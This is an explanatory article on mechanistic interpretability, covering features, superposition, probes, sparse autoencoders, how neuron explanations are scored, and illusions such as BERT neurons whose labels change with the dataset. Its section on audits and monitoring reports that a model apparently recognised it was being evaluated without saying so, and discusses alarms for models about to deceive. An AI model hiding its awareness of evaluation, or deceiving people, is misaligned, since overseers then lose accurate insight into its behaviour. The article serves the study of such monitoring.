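# Plausible interpretations and established explanations in language model interpretability

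## What separates a plausible interpretation from an established explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and methods for tasks such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers emerge without anyone writing them down. Interpretability researchers try to work out these methods afterwards, often by picking one part of the network and describing what it does. For example, they might report that a certain part detects legal language.

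A plausible interpretation is an account of a network that makes sense to people and fits the observations so far, but it can still be wrong. An established explanation has also passed tests that its serious rivals fail, within a stated range of inputs, and it remains open to revision.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In between, it gives each token a representation, a long list of numbers that it refines layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that each layer adds the outputs of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer to this list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the representation of "bank" can reflect an earlier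 "river". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the feed-forward network then transforms each token's representation independently. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Neurons sit in the feed-forward sublayer. For each token, a neuron outputs a single number, its activation. (The same word is also used for the list of numbers that a larger part of the model produces.) Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how the neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore study which texts raise a neuron's activation and how its vector affects later computation. A good description of those texts doesn't establish what the vector does.

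### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents, such as "mentions a dog", often as a direction in the space of activations. The term has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, but a model that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry nobody has worked out yet. The third counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They loosely adopted this one, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also conflate two things when they use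 "feature" both for the property in the text and for the neuron or direction inside the model that represents it.

If every feature had its own neuron, reading a network would be much easier. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons of this kind, but in large language models a clean match seemed rare. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. (How rare the clean ones are is now in dispute. Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.)

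According to the superposition hypothesis, the best-known account of polysemantic neurons, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since activity along one direction looks like slight activity along its neighbours. The interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

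*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small case in which a single number *h* stores two features. The value of *h* is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the mistake has probability *p*². For features that each appear in one text in a hundred, that is one text in ten thousand.

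The same survey shows why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, so they do not overlap. A researcher looking at the neurons would see the same sort of mixture that superposition produces, even though the cause is different.

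### Probes, autoencoders, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that a successful probe detects a correlation, and the model may not use the information. A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. In the one-number example, the best linear probe captures only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, while the simple nonlinear decoder recovers almost all of it.

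A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary entries correspond to features that the model holds in superposition. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and lie along directions.

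An intervention is any change that researchers make to a model's activations to see the effect. Ablation removes a part's activity, patching replaces it with activity from another input, and steering adds a chosen direction. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". Researchers can patch in activations from the same sentence about Italy and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This experiment identifies the parts that matter to the difference between the two prompts, but not the parts that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

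A circuit is a set of connected model parts that, according to researchers, carry out a task together. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, a kind of attention head (one of the separate units that make up an attention sublayer). Given the sequence A B A B A, some heads search for an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it, which lets the model predict B.

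### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Most of the later debate relies on this distinction. An interpretation can have either property without the other. For example, if developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and then use it to explain another model's decisions, its output will sound right but may not match how the other model decided.

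They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation is the model's reasoning. A false explanation harms the defendant more when it is more persuasive.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an account matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the account. Usefulness doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights appear with correct answers, but the highlighted words would have no connection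 to how the model reached its answers.

Improving one of the two qualities can also weaken the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that enforcing sparsity more strongly may make features look cleaner but lose information that a faithful account needs.

Jacovi and Goldberg called for measuring faithfulness in degrees, by task and by region of the input space, rather than as pass or fail. An interpretation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. Using degrees seems right, though the measurement is only as reliable as the test used to make it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction to explanations that models write about activations, and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

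Another complication is that "faithful" has two meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same distinction. In a case that Sharkey and colleagues mention, researchers found that a small model did modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) with a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Someone who had assumed that it added the way a person does would have predicted the correct answers but been wrong about the method. When researchers call a circuit faithful, they commonly mean that it comes close to reproducing the full model's behaviour on a task, which is the behavioural kind.

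### Observation, interpretation, explanation

Suppose a researcher runs a million passages through a model and finds that the twenty passages that most activate a certain neuron all come from contracts. The researcher could then make three statements that are easy to confuse.

The observation that this neuron was active on these texts is about as secure as an empirical statement can be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that measurements on a neural network are exact and that anyone can repeat the experiment perfectly.

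The interpretation that the neuron detects legal language extends to texts that nobody has run through the model, and it picks one of several descriptions that may fit the twenty passages equally well. Perhaps the neuron responds to formal prose in general, to numbered clauses, or to the word "shall". Sharkey and colleagues warn that people project their own concepts at this step. They also note that highly activating examples often yield a plausible reading even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the researcher has found a unit the model uses. Scoring methods, which test how well a written description predicts activations, can narrow the choice of description.

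The explanation is that the model uses the neuron in a particular way to produce a particular output, for instance to keep the next clause of a contract in legal wording. This is a claim about what happens after the neuron fires, so the twenty passages are not evidence for or against it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, list criteria for saying that activations represent a property. Under the information criterion, the activations must correlate with the property well enough for a probe to read it, which is enough to support an interpretation. Under the use criterion, removing the information should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Under the misrepresentation criterion, it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the input. For example, if researchers patch the relevant activations from a contract into a recipe, the model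 should become more likely to treat the recipe as a legal text. Use and misrepresentation help show what further evidence an established explanation needs, and testing either requires interventions. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim.

Sharkey and colleagues write that a description of a component is a hypothesis until someone validates it, and that researchers in the field have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

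### What "definitive" can mean

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability has to work like a natural science, by observing, conjecturing and trying to refute, even though a neural network is a mathematical object and researchers with access to one know every weight in it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), follows Karl Popper in holding that evidence can falsify an explanatory theory but never prove it true. On this view, an explanation can be "definitive" only in the sense that it has survived serious attempts to refute it, while its competitors have not.

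One definition of a valid mechanistic explanation sets four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as tools or the procedure for sampling text. It must be ontic, referring to real entities inside the model rather than just offering a useful rule of thumb. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable, yielding predictions that could fail. The claim "This neuron detects legal language" meets some of these conditions, but it doesn't describe a chain of causes leading to an output.

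An account that meets all four is suitable for testing but may still be false. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two research teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid mechanistic explanations that contradict each other. Choosing between rival explanations therefore requires further criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, success on data not used to build the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation is easy to vary, and therefore weak, if its defenders can adjust it to fit any unwelcome result.

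Researchers disagree about whether there is exactly one right explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a unique underlying explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They expect networks to allow several useful descriptions, just as biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one. The two views are closer than they look, because pluralists can accept two accounts at different levels but not two that contradict each other about the same step, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every interpretation holds at some chosen scale of precision. On either view, researchers should state a claim's limits, including the inputs it covers and how closely it is supposed to fit.

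The label "mechanistic" is little help in judging how strong a claim is. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term. The narrow technical use means research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to the output of one research community, or to AI interpretability as a whole. Only the narrow technical use requires a causal claim. Some researchers want to narrow it further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early work called mechanistic. The account of induction heads, for example, would not qualify because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

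### Interpretations in audits and monitoring

These distinctions matter in practice because developers now act on interpretations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another copy reconstructs the activation from those words. The AI company Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the results suggested that the model sometimes detected that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its output. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked the audit findings with independent methods.

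Demand for such readings is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now works mostly on present-day safety, partly out of concern that more of a model's reasoning does not appear in its written output. The team also investigates incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

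Monitoring a model and investigating why it misbehaved require different evidence. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a signal that only correlates with a behaviour can be useful for monitoring. An alarm that goes off both when a model recognises deception in a text and when it is about to deceive someone will still catch the second case, though it will also produce some false alarms. Errors matter more in an investigation, because developers who accept a plausible but unfaithful account of the cause may retrain the model against the wrong thing.

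## How are neuron explanations written and scored, and what does a high score show?

A language model has far too many neurons for people to label one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Most later work on automatic labelling builds on their method or criticises it.

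### From top activations to a score

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers run tens of thousands of short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. For a given neuron, they take the five excerpts with the highest activations and give them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as "legal proceedings".
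3. They give this explanation to GPT-4 again, now with other excerpts and no activations. In this role GPT-4 is the simulator, and it predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. They compare the predictions with the real activations.

Accounts differ on the numbers. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give the top 20 of 50,000 texts for the second step. The simulator stands in for a reader who knows only the label. If the label is good, that reader should be able to guess where the neuron fires.

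The comparison in the last step is a Pearson correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's released code, which amounts to:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all the excerpts combined. The result, called the simulation score, is 1 when the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The score depends on the pattern of the activations, not their size, so a simulator that predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 gets a perfect score when the real activations are 0, 0, 10, 0.

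An explanation's score depends heavily on which excerpts are used for scoring. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones.

They also devised a stricter measure, ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They divide this change by the change they get from replacing the real activations with the neuron's average activation, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the simulated values left the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they changed them as much as the average did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found that ablation scoring took a lot of compute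 and mostly used correlation, which seemed a reasonable proxy. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the simulated activations can replace the real ones, not what the neuron contributes.

### What the scores looked like

OpenAI's summary under the same title reports that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these explanations account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 such neurons. Either count is well below 1% of the neurons. OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Chen found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons.

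Scores fell in later layers and in larger subject models. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, although asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the explanation helped. In one experiment, the team had GPT-4 explain directions in activation space instead of single neurons, and adjusted each direction to raise its explanation score. In layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. Because the team chose the directions to raise this score, the increase isn't independent evidence that the model uses them.

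OpenAI acknowledged several limits. A neuron may behave in ways that no short phrase can capture, or respond to a concept for which people have no word. The method also leaves out a neuron's downstream effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Most importantly, the explanations do not cover the mechanism that produces a neuron's activity. Even a high-scoring explanation is "simply describing a correlation", so it could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

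### The legal-text neuron

An invented example shows how poorly a label can fit the data. Suppose researchers run 10,000 texts through a model, and 200 of them concern legal proceedings. One neuron fires on 400 texts, of which 120 are legal. Its 20 strongest activations are all on legal texts.

Someone who reads only the top 20 will conclude that the neuron detects legal proceedings. GPT-4 would probably write the same label. The full counts look different:

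| | Legal | Not legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Neuron is silent | 80 | 9,520 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

We can treat the neuron as a detector of legal texts. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on legal texts, is 120/400 = 0.30. Its recall, the share of legal texts on which it fires, is 120/200 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.40.

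The label is still partly right. The neuron fires on 60% of legal texts and about 3% of the others, so a legal text is about 21 times as likely to set it off. The data support the claim that the neuron fires much more often on legal texts than on other texts in this collection, and that its strongest activations are on legal texts, but not the claim that "this neuron detects legal proceedings". A researcher could try to rescue the label by counting only the 20 strongest activations. Precision would then rise to 1.00, but recall would drop to 20/200, or 0.10.

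The next step is to read the other 280 texts. If many of them describe referees' decisions or school disciplinary hearings, "someone rules on a dispute" might be a better label. If the texts have nothing in common, the neuron is probably polysemantic.

A top-and-random score would probably not reveal the problem. The label is wrong about the neuron on 360 of the 10,000 texts (280 false alarms and 80 misses), so the chance that it is right on all five random texts is 0.964⁵, or about 83%. The five top texts are all legal, so the label usually looks perfect on the full set of ten.

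### Do high-scoring explanations hold up?

Huang and colleagues examined OpenAI's best explanations and found much the same thing in real neurons. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every text that fits the explanation and on no other text. For example, the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" is false if the neuron fails to activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza".

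They drew 300 neurons at random from those with scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each. To find cases where a neuron failed to activate on text that fit its explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where the neuron activated on text that didn't fit, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

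Their precision and recall need care, because they judge the explanation as a predictor of the neuron and so swap the two names. (In their terms, the legal label has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30. F1 is 0.40 either way.) On average:

- Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neuron fired on 64% of the cases that fit its explanation.
- Recall was 0.50, meaning that only half of the cases on which the neuron fired fit the explanation.
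- F1 was 0.56. When they paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.

The explanations clearly carry information, but they are often wrong. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in one about Philadelphia. Another, labeled "color-related words", responded to violet and pink but not to magenta, and it also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

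Within this group, higher simulation scores didn't go with higher F1 either (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is harder to detect in such a narrow range. Still, nobody could have used the scores to tell which of these top-scoring labels were reliable.

A label with a near-perfect simulation score can still do badly if the scored excerpts don't include text that would expose its mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". In a top-and-random sample, the top excerpts all contain "2000" by construction, so they can't show that the label is wrong about "2001". The sample exposes the mistake only if at least one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

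Huang and colleagues' test is demanding because it counts any activation above zero and gives rare instances of a concept as much weight as common ones. OpenAI claimed only that such explanations cover most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, so a label could meet that claim and still fail this test. But people who see a neuron labelled "days of the week" will expect it to respond to every day, so the broader test seems right for how people use these labels.

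Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For example, a competent model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year that the model uses to answer, patching in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They applied this test to four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 27% of the OpenAI explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They patched groups of neurons because models spread such concepts across many neurons. They compared groups chosen by explanation score, at random, and by directly measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words.

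On most tasks, using explanation scores to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there the explanations did far worse than direct measurement. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but the explanations didn't identify these neurons.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This is limited evidence against the labels, because if hundreds of neurons carry the same information, changing one may do nothing even when its label is right. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels.

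Some of the trouble comes from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta or mozzarella counts. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Explanations this vague are hard to refute. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, though it would make explanations harder for most people to read.

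### Which metrics can tell a right label from a wrong one?

Researchers have scored neuron explanations in many ways, often without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought 19 studies into a common framework and found that almost every score compares two lists of numbers. One list holds the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records whether each input fits the explanation, according to human raters, an existing dataset or a model. The studies differ in the formula, the source of the second list, the dataset, and whether an input is a whole text or a single token.

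Researchers often test a label by showing people the inputs that most activate a neuron and asking whether the label describes them. This measures only recall (in Huang's sense, the share of firings that fit the label), so a label can get a perfect score by being broad. *Beyond Top Activations*, a later paper by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that crowdsourced evaluations still typically cover only the highest activations.

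The 2025 paper illustrates the problem using a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats. The explanation "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It ranks "pet" above both alternatives.

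Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the metrics that score explanations. Both start from a correct label and a list of the inputs that fit it. In the missing-labels test, they randomly delete half of the entries, which imitates a label that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests, for both real and simulated neurons.

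The table gives their results for real neurons, averaged over several vision and language models, for some of the 18 metrics. The second column shows each metric applied to the invented legal label, with the neuron's activation counted as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't.

| Metric | Legal label | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of firings that fit) | 0.30 | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
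| Precision (share of fitting inputs that fire) | 0.60 | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC (how well the label ranks firing inputs above silent ones) | 0.65 | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 1.00 in about 83% of samples | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 0.41 | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 | 0.40 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
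| IoU | 0.25 | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) also passed. Two metrics gave borderline results, and the rest failed.

Most of the failures happen because the neuron rarely fires. When a neuron fires on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test, but many neurons fire far less often. For example, the legal label has an accuracy of 96.4%, but almost any label would score about as high, because the neuron usually doesn't fire and the label usually doesn't apply. Predicting that the neuron never fires would score 96.0%.

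For the OpenAI method, the important comparison is between the two kinds of correlation. The formula is fine when researchers draw their inputs uniformly. With top-and-random sampling it fails the extra-labels test, because a sample so full of top activations behaves like recall and favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say that this explains why Huang's team found low F1 for explanations with very high simulation scores. (Bills and colleagues had noticed the tendency themselves: their list of contributions credits a team member with first seeing that explanations were overly broad.)

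Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Uniform correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while top-and-random correlation scored 0.66.

They describe passing the checks as necessary and not sufficient, and that seems right, since none of these metrics tests a neuron's causal role.

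### Labels that fit many features

Each of these scores measures how well one label fits one neuron or feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that the same label may fit many others. McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these features by hand for an earlier study, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features in 18 layers.

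McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking out one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label provides 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits leave someone who knows the label with the equivalent of a choice among about seven features.

Standard scores can't distinguish between two features that have the same label and fire on the same test texts, however different the features are elsewhere. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" shows that the label predicts when this feature fires, but the label may predict a hundred other features just as well. So when a researcher writes that a model "uses the plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, that phrase doesn't identify a particular feature.

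McCann proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. For each feature, researchers find several neighbours, which are other features that fire on similar texts. They collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only a neighbour. A model then uses the original feature's label to judge which text is more likely to activate that feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as ordinary scoring.

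The evidence comes from one collection of short labels, about three words on average, and nearly all of the most common ones concern grammatical number. The overlap may well be lower in a broader sample. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but didn't measure them. A shared label isn't always a mistake, since a model may represent plural nouns in several layers, in which case the features are distinct but related. Some of the experts' notes drew finer distinctions, such as "algebra contexts", which the short labels left out. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They count distinguishing a feature from similar ones among the stronger kinds of evidence for a description, and they rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak.

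### How researchers score explanations now

Much of the current work explains SAE features, which can number in the millions, so cost has shaped the methods. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its open-source tools would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four scores:

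- Simulation is the method of Bills and colleagues.
- In detection, a model reads the explanation and a set of passages, and judges which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing works in the same way, except that some tokens carry marks and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.
- For purity, a model rates how well natural passages match the concept, and researchers check whether the strongest activations fall on the matching ones.

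Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that simulation is still the most widespread scoring method. They warn that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. Detection takes less compute, but researchers often score it with AUC over top-activating and random passages, and AUC failed the extra-labels test.

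Random passages can also be a poor test of explanations for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so it can't test any explanation of the feature. They also object to giving every feature equal weight in an average score. Some features account for much more of a model's activity than others, and in the SAEs they examined, these dominant features were systematically less interpretable. A high average can therefore hide poor explanations of the dominant features.

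The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features while changing one thing at a time, such as the random draw of examples or the wording of the explanation. For simulation scores, the proportion of variance due to lasting differences between features was about zero when only the draw changed. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. Rewording the explanation made little difference to simulation or detection, which suggests that those scorers do respond to meaning, but it upset fuzzing scores badly. Averages over many features stayed fairly steady throughout. On these results, a researcher can say something about a population of features from such scores but very little about a single one, and a claim like "this neuron detects legal language" is always about a single one. (The choice of text collection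 changes scores too, and can create illusions of its own.)

Chen found an even odder problem, which is that a scorer can sometimes do well without the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing tests in which most activating passages have the strongest token exactly in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token carries a mark. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. (The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.)

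OpenAI's original data have a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's five top excerpts before the random ones, and a rule that predicts activity on those five and nowhere else scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token simulations. GPT-4 didn't have access to this order, so it couldn't have exploited it. But a rule that used only which excerpts were the top ones still scored higher than GPT-4's simulations.

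Scorers can still use explanations. Chen built a cleaner test for 49 features, with passages cut at random positions. A commercial scoring model scored 0.331 on it with the real explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among the features, so nearly all of its score depended on having the right explanation. Chen also did not find that the shortcut had changed which features ranked highest. The ranking on the cleaner test correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on Neuronpedia's passages. This is more reassuring than what van der Ben and colleagues found, but it comes from one scorer and a few dozen features. Chen recommends that researchers publish the best score available without the explanation next to every score they report, since 0.8 means little if a rule that doesn't use the explanation can reach 0.9.

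## How can an interpretation look convincing and still be false?

Chen's rule got high scores without using any explanation. Interpretations can go wrong in a similar way, because a clear pattern in a model's activations may have little to do with what the model learned. An interpretability illusion is a finding that looks like insight into the model but comes from the data, the method or the choice of examples. Patching experiments can also produce illusions, but many arise earlier, when researchers are only observing the model.

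### One neuron with several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed easy to label in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. When the researchers ran questions from the website Quora through the model, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked what songs meant. When they used passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label that didn't fit the other two.

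To see how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. They took the ten most activating sentences in a collection for randomly chosen neurons, and did the same for random directions in activation space. They mixed in sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two people then examined each set for a shared pattern, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both of them found a pattern in:

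- 80% of the 25 sets for neurons
- 82% of the 33 sets for random directions
- 14% of the 29 random sets

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the collection. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four. The result for random directions bears out the warning from Sharkey and colleagues about convincing labels for arbitrary directions. Nothing in BERT's training singled out these ones, yet they looked as meaningful as the neurons did. (What Bolukbasi and colleagues call a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence. It isn't a feed-forward neuron like the ones OpenAI labelled, so the percentages may not carry over.)

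"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its representation. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest along a given direction are often neighbours, which tend to share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in Norway might all belong to fishing families and the ten northernmost in Italy to Alpine farmers, even though "north" doesn't mean fishing or farming.

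The number of patterns found also depended on who judged the sentences. One judge found a pattern for 56% of the directions they looked at, while another reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection of sentences, and for only 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce. Five randomly ordered frequencies would rise or fall steadily about one time in 60, so this would happen in four independent collections about once in 13 million. But looking at the ten sentences with the highest activation is a poor way to find these directions, because sentences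 that share one concept usually share others.

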